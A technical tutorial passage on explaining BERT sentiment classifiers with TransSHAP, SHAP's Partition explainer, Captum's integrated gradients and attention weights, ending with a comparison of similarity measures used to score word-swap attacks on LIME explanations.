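KernelSHAP was designed for tables, where each input is a row of numbers, such as a customer's age and income. It is not built to handle strings or BERT's word fragments. *BERT meets Shapley* (Kokalj, Škrlj and colleagues, 2021) introduces an adapter called TransSHAP, which splits a text into words, selected punctuation marks and emojis, and gives each distinct item a number. KernelSHAP then alters this row of numbers as it would any other. For every altered row, TransSHAP converts the numbers back into words, passes them to BERT's tokenizer and returns the classifier's probabilities. BERT still processes fragments such as "scroll" and "##ing", but KernelSHAP handles only whole words, so "scrolling" gets one score.

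TransSHAP also displays explanations differently, drawing a bar for each word in sentence order with the text underneath. SHAP's plot at the time showed the words with the strongest effects as arrows of different lengths, and LIME's sorted the words by score. In one example of a TransSHAP plot, for a tweet the classifier labels negative, "hate" has a long bar in favour of the label and "lol" has a short one against it.

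Kokalj and colleagues showed the three displays of the same example to researchers and PhD students, most of whom had some experience with classifiers or explanation methods. They received 38 completed surveys:

| Display | Layout score (1 to 5) | Would use it | Ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3.13 | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| TransSHAP | 3.66 | 42.1% | 40.0% |
| SHAP | 2.42 | 34.2% | 5.7% |

TransSHAP had the best layout score, but more people ranked LIME first. The gap in the "would use it" column is one respondent. The survey measured how much people liked the displays for a single example and did not test whether the attribution scores were faithful. The classifier being explained was a multilingual BERT fine-tuned on 87,428 English tweets with three sentiment labels, and its accuracy was 66.6%.

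The main weakness Kokalj and colleagues acknowledge is that TransSHAP replaces hidden words with randomly sampled ones, which can produce sentences that make no sense. They planned to use a language model to choose better replacements.

### Owen values and the Partition explainer

The SHAP library now has its own algorithm for text, the Partition explainer. It saves time by treating neighbouring tokens as groups. A binary tree joins tokens into small groups and small groups into larger ones, up to the whole text, and the explainer works down from the top:

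1. It runs the classifier on the full text and on a fully masked text.
2. It splits the text into its two main branches and runs the classifier with only the first branch visible, then with only the second.
3. It gives each branch the average of two effects, one measured with the other branch masked and one with it visible.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 inside each branch, until it reaches single tokens or exhausts its budget.

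The results are Owen values, which are Shapley values restricted to orders that keep each group together. If "not very" is a group, for example, the two orders in which "good" arrives between "not" and "very" drop out. The choice of groups changes the scores of the toy classifier slightly:

| Grouping | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley) | −0.433 | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| "not very" and "good" | −0.425 | 0.00 | +0.075 |
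| "not" and "very good" | −0.45 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

Every row still sums to −0.35. According to SHAP's documentation, Owen and Shapley values are identical for linear models, but BERT is not linear. The terminology varies, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* uses "Owen values" for a single level of groups and "recursive Owen values" or "Winter values" for nested groups, as in a text tree.

Besides being faster, grouping keeps a phrase's total score from depending on the classifier's outputs for fragments of the phrase. With "very good" as a group, its total of +0.10 depends only on the outputs for the empty text, "not", "very good" and the full sentence. Outputs for text with "very" but not "good" affect only how the +0.10 is split between the two words. The total score is therefore more trustworthy than the scores of the parts when a phrase makes no sense broken up.

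According to the documentation, the computation needed for an exact result grows with the square of the number of tokens when the tree is balanced. Counting the steps above gives 2(*M*² − 1)/3 + 2 runs of the classifier for *M* tokens. This is 172 runs for 16 tokens, 684 for 32 and 10,924 for 128.

### What the library does by default

A user can pass a Hugging Face classification pipeline directly to `shap.Explainer`. *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, an example in SHAP's official documentation, does this with a DistilBERT model and film reviews, and the library selects the Partition explainer. In an older copy of the source code, *_explainer.py* selects it whenever the input is text and a token tree is available. The same file uses the pipeline's own tokenizer to build the masker, which hides parts of the text.

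By default, the text masker replaces each hidden token with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "..." if the tokenizer has none. The `max_evals` parameter limits how many times SHAP runs the classifier on each text. Its default is at most 500 times in an older copy of SHAP's `_partition.py`, but the current API documentation doesn't give a default, so setting it explicitly is safest. The scores are in probabilities unless the user specifies otherwise.

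This version sets the main options by hand and continues the LIME code from the previous section:

```python
import shap
from transformers import pipeline

clf = pipeline("text-classification", model=path, top_k=None)
model = shap.models.TransformersPipeline(clf, rescale_to_logits=True)
masker = shap.maskers.Text(clf.tokenizer)

explainer = shap.Explainer(model, masker)
sv = explainer([text], max_evals=2000)
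print(sv.base_values[0, label], sv.values[0][:, label].sum())
shap.plots.text(sv[:, :, label])
```

The two printed numbers should add up to the classifier's output for the text. Long texts need shortening first to fit the model, so the official example cuts its reviews to 500 characters.

Unlike LIME, SHAP is under active development. Version 0.52.0 came out on 28 May 2026 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026). Version 0.48.0, from June 2025, added a Coalition explainer for user-defined groups.

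A default SHAP explanation takes about a tenth of the compute of a LIME explanation because it runs the model 500 times instead of 5,000. On a computer with an Apple graphics chip, the official SHAP example explained 20 shortened reviews in 2 minutes 32 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 reviews would take about two hours. A full-size BERT would take longer than DistilBERT.

### What replaces a hidden word

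The Shapley value formula does not specify how to compute *v(S)*, so someone has to decide what replaces the missing words in the classifier's input. Sarpong and Commey call *v* the value function and consider it often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. They describe three standard options. The simplest is a single fixed replacement, which the text masker uses. The second averages the classifier's output over replacements drawn without regard to the remaining words, and TransSHAP comes close to this. The third draws replacements that fit the remaining words, which keeps the text natural but requires a good model of the language. The second and third options give the same scores only if the words are statistically independent, and words in a sentence are not.

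Even two fixed replacements can give very different results. SHAP's sentiment example hides "like this" in "I like this movie." The classifier's log-odds for "positive" fall from 5.16 to 0.60 when two mask tokens replace the words, but only to 4.22 when a single "..." replaces them. The measured effect of the same two words is therefore 4.56 or 0.94, which differ by a factor of almost five. The corresponding probabilities of "positive" are 65% and 99%. Both are real classifier outputs, so readers can't interpret the effect without knowing which replacement was used.

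A user can change what replaces masked words without noticing. SHAP's *Using custom functions and tokenizers* shows how to get scores for whole words by giving the masker a tokenizer that splits the text at spaces and punctuation. Such a tokenizer has no mask token, so the masker falls back on "...". The scores then differ from the default ones because the units are larger and the replacement is different. Setting `mask_token` explicitly separates these two effects, and setting it to an empty string should delete the words instead of replacing them.

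*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) leaves the classifier's output out of the calculation and defines *v* from attention weights, the numbers that control how much each token draws on the others inside the network. The scores still follow Shapley's formula, but they divide up attention instead of the prediction.

### Probabilities or log-odds

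The official sentiment example explains the same two reviews in both probability and log-odds. In the second review, "Worth" has the largest effect on the probability (+0.164), followed by "interesting" (+0.115) and "but" (−0.114). In log-odds, "but" has the largest effect (−1.74) and "Worth" is fourth. Which word ranks as most important in this review therefore depends on the unit, which is set by one argument in the code.

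The saturation of probabilities near 0 and 1, described in the first section, is a better reason to use log-odds than the one SHAP's documentation gives. The documentation recommends log-odds because probabilities "are not additive", and adds that the conversion makes the scores sum correctly to the output. The claim about the sum is misleading, because the scores in the probability run of the same example also add up, from 0.437 to 0.924 for the first review.

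Log-odds also distort the scores, because they magnify small differences between probabilities close to 0 or 1. In the toy classifier, switching to log-odds changes the score of "very" from −0.008 to +0.008, and the score of "good" rises from about a fifth of the size of the score of "not" to about a quarter. The ferret library runs the same Partition explainer on softmax probabilities, so its scores are on a different scale from those in SHAP's own BERT example, which uses log-odds.

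### Budget and grouping

The first review in the official example has about 130 tokens, so an exact result would take around 11,000 model runs. The default limit allows less than 5% of that number. The explainer uses these runs to split the token groups with the largest effects, then divides the credit for each unsplit group equally among its tokens.

Identical scores on neighbouring tokens are a sign that SHAP exhausted its evaluation budget before it could score them separately. In the first review, the eight tokens in "Sci-fi movies/TV are usually" share a log-odds score of −0.135, so this run doesn't show whether "usually" matters more than "movies". A larger `max_evals` would show it, but the run would take proportionally longer. The explanation also changes as the budget grows, because credit that was spread evenly moves to particular tokens. Comparing a run at 500 evaluations with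 one at 2,000 shows which scores have settled.

The tree follows the order of the tokens, and its groups do not always match phrases a reader would recognise. In the official example, "painfully one" and "-dimensional" are in separate groups, while "it is to good" is a single group. A user who cares about a particular phrase can supply another tree, which changes the scores again. A later section covers people who choose such settings to mislead.

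### Reading a text plot

SHAP's text plot colours each token or group of tokens red if it raised the output for the chosen label and blue if it lowered it. In a plot for the label "negative", insults are therefore red. TransSHAP nearly reverses this scheme, using red for words that oppose the prediction.

Token groups are easy to misread. In the first review's log-odds plot, the entry for "it is to good" is "1.448 / 4", which means that four tokens have a combined score of 1.448. A single "good" near the end of the review scores 1.422, so it is about four times as important per token, although the group is listed first. A group usually means that the explainer reached its limit on model evaluations before splitting the words, so it isn't evidence that the classifier treats them as a unit.

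The base value is the model's output for the fully masked text, a row of mask tokens. It is not the classifier's average output or a neutral starting point. In the official example it is 0.437 for one review and 0.461 for the other. If it were 0.90 for a review that the classifier rated 0.92 positive, the SHAP values of the words would sum to only 0.02, and the review could appear to contain almost no evidence for that rating, even if it were enthusiastic.

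Another mistake is to assume that the plot shows whether the text is actually positive or negative. The first review complains about cheap sets, stilted dialogue and one-dimensional characters, yet the classifier rates it 92% positive. In the probability plot, the word "good" contributes most, at +0.268, but it comes from a passage about people who think that *Babylon 5* is good science fiction, and the reviewer disagrees with them. The explanation looks wrong as a reading of the review, but it is useful because it points to a plausible cause of the classifier's error.

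SHAP's BERT example explains the sentence "i didnt feel humiliated", which the classifier labels as sadness with log-odds of 5.63, or a probability of 0.996. The scores are +6.54 for "humiliated", +1.22 for "feel", −0.20 for "i" and −0.09 for "didnt". Small scores need the most care. The one for "didnt" could mean that the classifier ignores the negation, or it could be the average of larger effects that cancel, as happened on a smaller scale with "very" in the toy classifier. Running the classifier on "i feel humiliated" would separate the two explanations. If the log-odds stay close to 5.63, "didnt" made little difference to this prediction.

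## Using gradients and attention, and choosing a library

LIME and SHAP estimate a word's effect by hiding it and running BERT again. Anyone who has the model's parameters can instead calculate gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. One backward pass through the network produces gradients for every token, so the fastest gradient methods need only one pass, while LIME needs 5,000. The usual tool is Captum, a library for PyTorch models. According to *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch*, it also includes LIME and several SHAP variants, all with the same interface.

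### Saliency and gradient × input

A token's ID is a whole number and cannot change slightly, so these methods take the gradient at the embeddings. Let *Xᵢⱼ* be the *j*-th number in the embedding of token *i*, and *f* the output to explain. Saliency, in the form that Ivankay and colleagues use for BERT, adds up the absolute gradients of the token's 768 numbers. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the number itself and keeps the sign:

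$$\text{Saliency}_i = \sum_j \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{ij}}\right| \qquad\qquad \text{GxI}_i = \sum_j X_{ij}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{ij}}$$

Saliency is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word supports the label or opposes it.

The toy classifier for "not very good" has outputs only for words that are present or absent. To calculate gradients we also need the values in between, and the simplest choice is to interpolate linearly in each word. With *n*, *v* and *g* running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present) for "not", "very" and "good", the eight rows of the table become

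$$f = 0.50 - 0.10n + 0.40g - 0.60ng + 0.05vg - 0.10nvg$$

At the full text, the gradients are −0.80 for "not", −0.05 for "very" and −0.25 for "good", which equal the leave-one-out scores. Gradient × input gives the same numbers because all three inputs equal 1, and saliency gives their absolute values.

On a real BERT, the match with leave-one-out disappears because the output does not change at a constant rate as a word fades out. Sarpong and Commey give an example with one input, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, but it has flattened out by *x* = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. Saliency and gradient × input would therefore rate the input as almost irrelevant, although it accounts for the entire output. This problem is called saturation.

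### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan published in 2017, avoids saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input *B* to the text:

$$\text{IG}_i = \sum_j (X_{ij} - B_{ij}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(B + \alpha(X - B)\big)}{\partial X_{ij}}\, d\alpha$$

A computer replaces the integral with a sum. Lecture slides from Stanford break the calculation into five steps:

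1. Choose a number of steps *m* and list the fractions 1/*m*, 2/*m* and so on up to 1.
2. For each fraction, move the embeddings that far from the baseline towards the text.
3. Calculate the gradient at each of these points.
4. Average the gradients.
5. Multiply the average by the difference between the text's embeddings and the baseline's.

For the toy classifier, the path runs from the empty text to the full one, with all three words fading in together:

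| Points used | not | very | good | Sum (should be −0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline only | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| Full text only (gradient × input) | −0.80 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −1.10 |
| 5 equal steps | −0.504 | −0.014 | +0.026 | −0.492 |
| 50 equal steps | −0.440 | −0.009 | +0.085 | −0.364 |
| Exact integral | −0.433 | −0.008 | +0.092 | −0.350 |

The gradient for "good" starts at +0.40 and falls to −0.25 as we gradually add "not" alongside it, and the integral averages over this change. The exact scores equal the Shapley values from the previous section because we interpolated the output linearly in each word. BERT's output isn't linear in each word, so integrated gradients and SHAP usually disagree on real classifiers.

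The scores add up to the difference in output because, at each point on the path, the gradient times a small movement gives the resulting change in output. Adding these changes over all tokens and points gives the total change from the baseline to the text. However, an embedding halfway between the baseline and "good" belongs to no word in BERT's vocabulary, so integrated gradients also depends on how the classifier behaves on inputs that were not in its training data.

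### Running it in Captum

This code continues the LIME example, reusing its `path`, `tokenizer`, `text` and `label`:

```python
from captum.attr import LayerIntegratedGradients

net = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    path, attn_implementation="eager").eval()
enc = tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt", truncation=True)
ids, mask = enc["input_ids"], enc["attention_mask"]

special = torch.tensor(tokenizer.get_special_tokens_mask(
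    ids[0].tolist(), already_has_special_tokens=True)).bool()
baseline = ids.masked_fill(~special, tokenizer.pad_token_id)
others = [k for k in range(net.config.num_labels) if k != label]

def log_odds(ids, mask):
    z = net(input_ids=ids, attention_mask=mask).logits
    return z[:, label] - torch.logsumexp(z[:, others], dim=1)

lig = LayerIntegratedGradients(log_odds, net.bert.embeddings)
attr, delta = lig.attribute(ids, baselines=baseline,
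                            additional_forward_args=(mask,),
                            n_steps=50, return_convergence_delta=True)
token_scores = attr.sum(dim=-1).squeeze(0)
print(token_scores.sum(), delta)
```

The function returns log-odds, not the class score of one label. A word that raises the "positive" and "negative" scores by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it would get a large attribution if we explained the "positive" score alone. The SHAP code also uses log-odds, so the results are in the same unit.

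Sarpong and Commey say that 20 to 300 steps is usual. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses 50 by default, with Gauss–Legendre quadrature, which spaces the points unevenly and weights them. On the toy classifier, this method would need only two points to be exact. Captum runs all the steps as one batch unless the user sets `internal_batch_size`, so a long text can exhaust a graphics card's memory.

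The second value, `delta`, is the sum of the scores minus the true difference between the model's output for the text and for the baseline. In the toy table it is −0.142 after 5 equal steps and −0.014 after 50. If `delta` is large, Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* advises raising `n_steps`. A small `delta` means that the integral was calculated accurately or that errors on different tokens cancelled, but it isn't evidence that the baseline was sensible or the attribution faithful.

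The check works only on raw scores. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial that applies the method to a question-answering BERT, divides the scores by their norm before plotting them. The plotted totals of 1.43 and 2.00 therefore don't measure the difference in output.

### Zero embedding or padding token

The tutorial's baseline, like the one in the code above, keeps the classification and separator tokens and replaces every ordinary token with the padding token, which normally fills up short texts in a batch. Ivankay and colleagues instead use all-zero embeddings as the baseline.

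Captum's default baseline is zero, but its meaning depends on the input. For a matrix of embeddings, the baseline is the zero vector, and for a list of token IDs, as in the code above, it is the token with ID 0. In BERT this is the padding token, according to a code example on GitHub that also shows how to substitute another, such as the token for unknown words. In RoBERTa, ID 0 is the start-of-text token.

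Neither all-zero embeddings nor padding tokens are a neutral baseline. No token has an all-zero embedding. Padding tokens do exist in BERT's vocabulary, but an attention mask usually hides them. The tutorial leaves them unmasked, so the model has to process a sequence of tokens it normally ignores.

The choice of baseline also affects the special tokens. If the baseline keeps the classification token, the token's embedding does not change along the path and its score is zero. With an all-zero baseline, the token receives a share of the total, so the scores in a plot that omits it no longer sum to that total. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which a zero baseline and an average baseline can give opposite signs to most features of the same input. Running both baselines takes little compute, and a word's score is poor evidence if its sign changes between them.

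### Merging fragments into words

Captum returns one score per token, while people want one per word. The tutorial's sentence contains "empower", which BERT's tokenizer splits into "em" and "##power". Common ways to merge the fragments are to add their scores, average them, or keep the one with the largest absolute value. With invented scores, each rule ranks a different word first:

| Word | Fragment scores | Sum | Average | Largest absolute value |
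|---|---|---|---|---|
| scrolling | +0.20, +0.16 | **+0.36** | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| support | +0.25 | +0.25 | **+0.25** | +0.25 |
| empower | +0.50, −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 | **+0.50** |

For integrated gradients and SHAP, summing the fragment scores is the natural rule because it preserves the total. But rare words and names split into many fragments, whose small scores can add up to a high one. This problem is worst for saliency, where no fragment can have a negative score. Averaging removes the advantage of having many fragments, but may obscure one important fragment among unimportant ones. The third rule preserves that fragment's score but leaves out everything that offsets it, as the "empower" example shows.

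The merging rule also matters when someone compares a text with an edited copy. If the edit replaces a one-token word with a synonym that splits into three fragments, part of the change in the word's score may come from the merging.

### Attention weights

BERT already calculates numbers that look like word scores, the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. In each layer, the weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

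$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here *sᵢⱼ* measures how well token *j* matches what token *i* is looking for, and the weights for each *i* sum to one. The smaller BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so a single text produces 144 tables of weights. Getting one score per token means choosing among them. A common choice is the classification token's row in the last layer, averaged over the heads:

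```python
with torch.no_grad():
    out = net(**enc, output_attentions=True)
attention_scores = out.attentions[-1][0, :, 0, :].mean(dim=0)
```

Attention rollout uses all the layers instead. It averages each layer's attention weights with the identity matrix, which links each token only to itself, and multiplies the results together. With either method, the attention scores are the same for every label, because the network calculates attention before the class scores. The attention scores therefore can't separate words that support "positive" from words that oppose it.

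When Captum's developers plotted the attention weights of their question-answering BERT, much of the attention fell on the separator and classification tokens and on the diagonal, where each token attends to itself. They concluded that the weights were not a trustworthy measure of importance. Attributing the model's output to the attention matrices gave a more informative pattern, but they tried this on only one question and one sentence.

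Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains a prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that it does not, because they could often find very different attention weights that led to almost the same prediction, which makes it hard to defend the original weights as the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation need not be the only possible one, and that the alternative weights count against attention only if a trained model could plausibly produce them. Both pairs of researchers worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design with a single attention layer. The case for raw weights is weaker in BERT, which has many layers. By the last layer, each token's vector already contains information from the others, so a high weight on "good" may reflect the "not" that came before it. Sarpong and Commey regard attention as at best a partial attribution, since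 it shows where the model attends but not why that matters for the output.

### Toolkits that run and score several methods

The ferret library runs several explainers on one Hugging Face classifier and scores the results. In *EvalxNLP*, Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) report that ferret has five attribution methods and six metrics, and they consider it the only earlier library with adequate features for text. They object to its faithfulness metrics, which remove whole tokens and were found inaccurate by later research.

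Their own framework, EvalxNLP, has eight methods. Five use gradients or modified gradients: saliency, gradient × input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation. The other three use altered texts: LIME, SHAP's Partition explainer and a SHAP variant that scores interactions between words. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity on the text with its activity on a baseline and carries the differences back to the input in one pass. EvalxNLP can also send the scores to a large language model, which puts them into words but does not add an explanation of its own.

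The metrics cover three properties:

- **Faithfulness.** Two "soft" metrics randomly drop parts of the tokens' embeddings. Dropping more of the high-scoring tokens should change the prediction a lot, and dropping more of the low-scoring ones should change it little. Two other metrics remove the top tokens step by step and record how quickly the model's performance falls.
- **Plausibility.** Three metrics compare the scores with the phrases that human annotators marked as reasons for the label.
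- **Complexity.** Two metrics measure how concentrated the scores are. One is entropy, which for four words is 1.39 if they share the importance equally and 0.17 if one word has 97% of it.

Dhaini and colleagues tested the framework on 2,000 film reviews with a sentiment classifier based on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. DeepLIFT had the best faithfulness scores overall, particularly on the soft metrics. SHAP had the best plausibility scores, and integrated gradients had the best complexity scores.

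This ranking comes from one model and one dataset. SHAP leads on plausibility, which is not evidence of faithfulness. DeepLIFT's lead on the soft metrics is more relevant to faithfulness, but those metrics still rely on giving the classifier damaged embeddings. According to Captum's documentation, its DeepLIFT also does not support every type of activation function, so anyone who uses it on a transformer should check that the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline.

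Guided backpropagation needs more caution. Sarpong and Commey report that on image classifiers, its output looked much the same after researchers replaced the model's weights with random numbers. An attribution that barely changes under this test cannot be explaining what the model learned. Saliency and integrated gradients passed the test, which is easy to repeat on a BERT classifier.

In a separate study, 20 people tried EvalxNLP before it had the language-model feature and gave it average ratings above 3 out of 5 on every criterion. The ratings measure only usability. EvalxNLP also has no metric for robustness, which Dhaini and colleagues leave to future work, so its ranking doesn't show which methods are hard to manipulate.

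### Choosing a library

The choice of library usually depends on access to the model. If a supplier provides only probabilities, Captum's gradient methods are unavailable, and SHAP is the best maintained of the other three libraries. If the model itself is available, integrated gradients takes about 50 forward and backward passes and gives the same result on every run, apart from tiny numerical differences. Running SHAP as well is a useful check because it makes different assumptions. Both methods should explain the same label in the same unit and merge word fragments by the same rule. Otherwise, differences between their results will mostly reflect the settings.

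Captum is still in use and supported. Its current version on PyPI is 0.9.0, which requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later. Anaconda's *captum* page shows an update on 17 April 2026. Its developers have retired Captum Insights, a visual interface, but the attribution methods work without it.

| | LIME | ELI5 (TextExplainer) | SHAP (Partition) | Captum (integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
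| Access needed | Probabilities | Probabilities | Probabilities or class scores, and a tokenizer | Parameters and gradients of a PyTorch model |
| Model calls per text | 5,000 | 5,000 | Up to `max_evals`; 500 in an older default | 50 forward and backward passes; 1 for saliency |
| Unit explained | Distinct words, or single occurrences | Words and neighbouring pairs | Tokens or groups of tokens | Tokens |
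| Source of randomness | Which words it deletes | Which words it deletes | None with fixed settings; KernelSHAP samples subsets | None with fixed settings |
| Built-in checks | R² and the surrogate's prediction for the text | Accuracy and KL divergence on held-out samples | Scores sum to the output difference, by construction | Convergence delta |
| Maintenance status in 2026 | Last release June 2020 | Version 0.16.0, probably April 2025 | Active; version 0.52.0, May 2026 | Supported; version 0.9.0, package page updated April 2026 |

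## Measuring how far two explanations differ, and how much they vary without an attack

LIME and ELI5 delete words at random, so two explanations of the same unedited text can differ. A tester has to know how large this difference usually is, called the ordinary variation, before blaming an edit for a changed explanation. Measuring it requires an explanation similarity, a number for how alike two attributions are. Researchers use many such measures, and in one experiment described below, the choice of measure changed an attack's success rate from zero to 100%.

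### Comparing scores, ranks and sets

Suppose a classifier sorts patients' notes by diagnosis, and the explanation of "Skin rash, worse in winter, and joint pain" lists five words. Somebody replaces "worse" with "harsher". The diagnosis stays the same, but the scores (invented here) change:

| Word | Score before | Rank before | Score after | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joint | 0.32 | 1 | 0.29 | 4 |
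| pain | 0.31 | 2 | 0.31 | 2 |
| skin | 0.30 | 3 | 0.32 | 1 |
| rash | 0.29 | 4 | 0.30 | 3 |
| winter | 0.02 | 5 | 0.02 | 5 |

The list "joint, pain, skin, rash, winter" has become "skin, pain, rash, joint, winter".

Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves. With φ for the old scores, ψ for the new ones and a bar for the mean, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\phi_i-\bar\phi)(\psi_i-\bar\psi)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\phi_i-\bar\phi)^2\,\sum_i (\psi_i-\bar\psi)^2}}$$

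Here it is 0.99, where 1 is the maximum. Four of the words have nearly equal scores in both explanations and "winter" scores far lower, so the order of the four has little effect on the value.

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations use only the ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} \qquad\qquad \tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

For Spearman's ρ, *dᵢ* is the change in word *i*'s rank and *n* is the number of words. The changes are 3, 0, 2, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 14, so ρ is 0.30. For Kendall's τ, *C* is the number of word pairs that keep their order and *D* is the number that reverse it. Four of the ten pairs reverse ("joint" with each of "pain", "skin" and "rash", and "pain" with "skin"), so τ is 0.20.

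Whether 0.99 or 0.30 describes the change better depends on how the explanation is displayed. In a sorted list, "joint" falls from first place to fourth, but if the words are shaded by score, nobody would see a difference. Random noise also reorders a list most easily when scores are nearly tied, as they are here.

Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest words that both explanations have in common. The top three share "pain" and "skin", so the overlap is 2/3. This sounds high, but two random orderings of five words would share 3/5 of their top three on average. The Jaccard index divides the number of words in both lists by the number of words in either:

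$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1.00 for the full lists because it ignores the order of the lists. For the top three words it is 2/4, or 0.50, which describes the same change as the overlap of 2/3.

The centre of mass is the average position of the words in the text, weighted by the absolute size of their scores. In the eight-word note it moves from 4.60 to 4.46, a shift of about a seventh of a word. ExplainFooler, an attack covered in the next section, is designed to make this shift as large as possible. But the centre can stay still while the scores change a lot. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) gives the example of five words whose scores go from 1, 0, 5, 0, 1 to 1.3, 1.2, 2, 1.2, 1.3. The centre stays on the third word, although that word's score falls by more than half. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores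 is also still 0.995, because it depends on their pattern and not their size.

### Rank-biased overlap

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations have two drawbacks for word-swap attacks. They give a swap at the bottom of the list as much weight as one at the top, and they need the same words in both lists. If an attacker replaces "pain" with "ache", neither word has a rank in the other explanation. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed rank-biased overlap (RBO) for such cases, with search-engine results as their example. It calculates the overlap of the top one, top two, top three and so on, and averages them with weights that shrink down the list:

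$$\text{RBO}(A,B,p) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d} \cap B_{1:d}|}{d}$$

*A*₁:ᵈ is the set of the top *d* words in list *A*. The parameter *p* lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller *p* puts more of the weight on the top ranks. In the example, the overlaps at depths one to five are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1 and 1. If we stop at depth five, RBO is 0.30 for *p* = 0.5 and 0.24 for *p* = 0.9.

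These two numbers are hard to compare, because stopping early leaves out the weight of all later depths. That is 3% of the total for *p* = 0.5 and 59% for *p* = 0.9, so even two identical five-word lists would score only 0.97 and 0.41. There are two common corrections. One divides by the maximum, and the other assumes that the overlap at the last depth continues forever:

| Version of RBO | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
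|---|---|---|
| Cut at depth five | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Divided by its maximum | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Extrapolated | 0.33 | 0.83 |

For *p* = 0.9, the same pair of lists can therefore score 0.24, 0.58 or 0.83. The extrapolated value, 0.83, is high because both lists contain the same five words and more than half of the weight falls on depths beyond five. A study that reports RBO should give *p*, the length of the lists and the version of RBO used.

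### How the measure changes an attack's success rate

Early attacks on text explanations usually stopped after replacing a fixed share of the words, as *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) points out. Calculating a success rate also requires a similarity threshold. At a threshold of 30%, for example, an attack succeeds if it brings the similarity between the two explanations down to 30%.

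Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, compared nine measures at thresholds of 30, 40, 50 and 60%. They used the word-swap attack XAIFooler against LIME explanations of a DistilBERT classifier, with a batch of 50 attacks for each measure and threshold. The texts were tweets averaging 11 words and descriptions of symptoms averaging 29. Film reviews would have taken about 125 days of computation. These are some of the success rates:

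| Measure | Tweets, 30% | Tweets, 60% | Symptoms, 30% | Symptoms, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall" | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spearman's footrule | 14% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| Jaccard index | 2% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
| Jaccard, weighted by score | 0% | 5% | 0% | 14% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 6% | 24% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.7 | 0% | 40% | 2% | 30% |
| RBO, *p* = 0.9 | 0% | 28% | 0% | 28% |

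Spearman's footrule adds up the absolute changes in rank. In the worked example, the sum is 6 out of a possible 12, which gives a similarity of 0.50. With 50 attacks per cell, a rate of 40% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the small differences in the table could be due to chance.

The "Kendall" row needs a correction. Burger and colleagues describe the measure as the number of pairwise inversions, which is what Kendall's τ uses, but they print this formula:

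$$\sum_{i=1}^{\min(|A|,|B|)} \mathbb{1}\big[A[i] \neq B[i]\big] + \big||A|-|B|\big|$$

It counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. In the worked example, three of five positions differ, which gives a similarity of 0.40, while counting reversed pairs gives 0.60 because four of ten are reversed. The gap can be much larger. If the last of 20 words moves to the top, every other word moves down one place, so all 20 positions differ and the similarity is zero. Counting reversed pairs would give 0.90, because only 19 of the 190 pairs are reversed.

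The paper's results also fit the printed formula better than the description. In one example, "heartburn" stays first while "eat" and "choking" trade second and fourth place, and the Kendall similarity is 0.10. If the measure counted inversions, a similarity that low would mean that nine pairs in ten had changed order. A companion paper, *Quantifying True Robustness* (2025), also applies its version of the measure to words "at an equal location". The success rates of 95 to 100% are therefore evidence against measuring similarity by matching positions, not against Kendall's τ, which the experiment probably did not include. Burger and colleagues attribute the high rates to LIME's own instability, which is compatible with the formula because a little noise in one word's score can shift every word below it.

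With *p* = 0.5, RBO gives the same success rates at the 50% and 60% thresholds, 40% for tweets and 24% for symptoms, because at either threshold it only tests whether the top word has changed. RBO cannot fall below about 0.69 while the top word stays in first place, however the other words change, and it cannot exceed 0.50 once another word takes first place.

*The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (Burger, Walter and Le, 2024) reports the same success rates as the 2025 paper but gives the extrapolated RBO formula, while the 2025 paper gives the one that stops at the end of the list. Under the 2025 formula, two identical 11-word explanations would have a similarity of only 0.69 for *p* = 0.9, so a small change would cross the 60% threshold. The attack crossed it only 28% of the time, so the extrapolated formula more likely produced the results.

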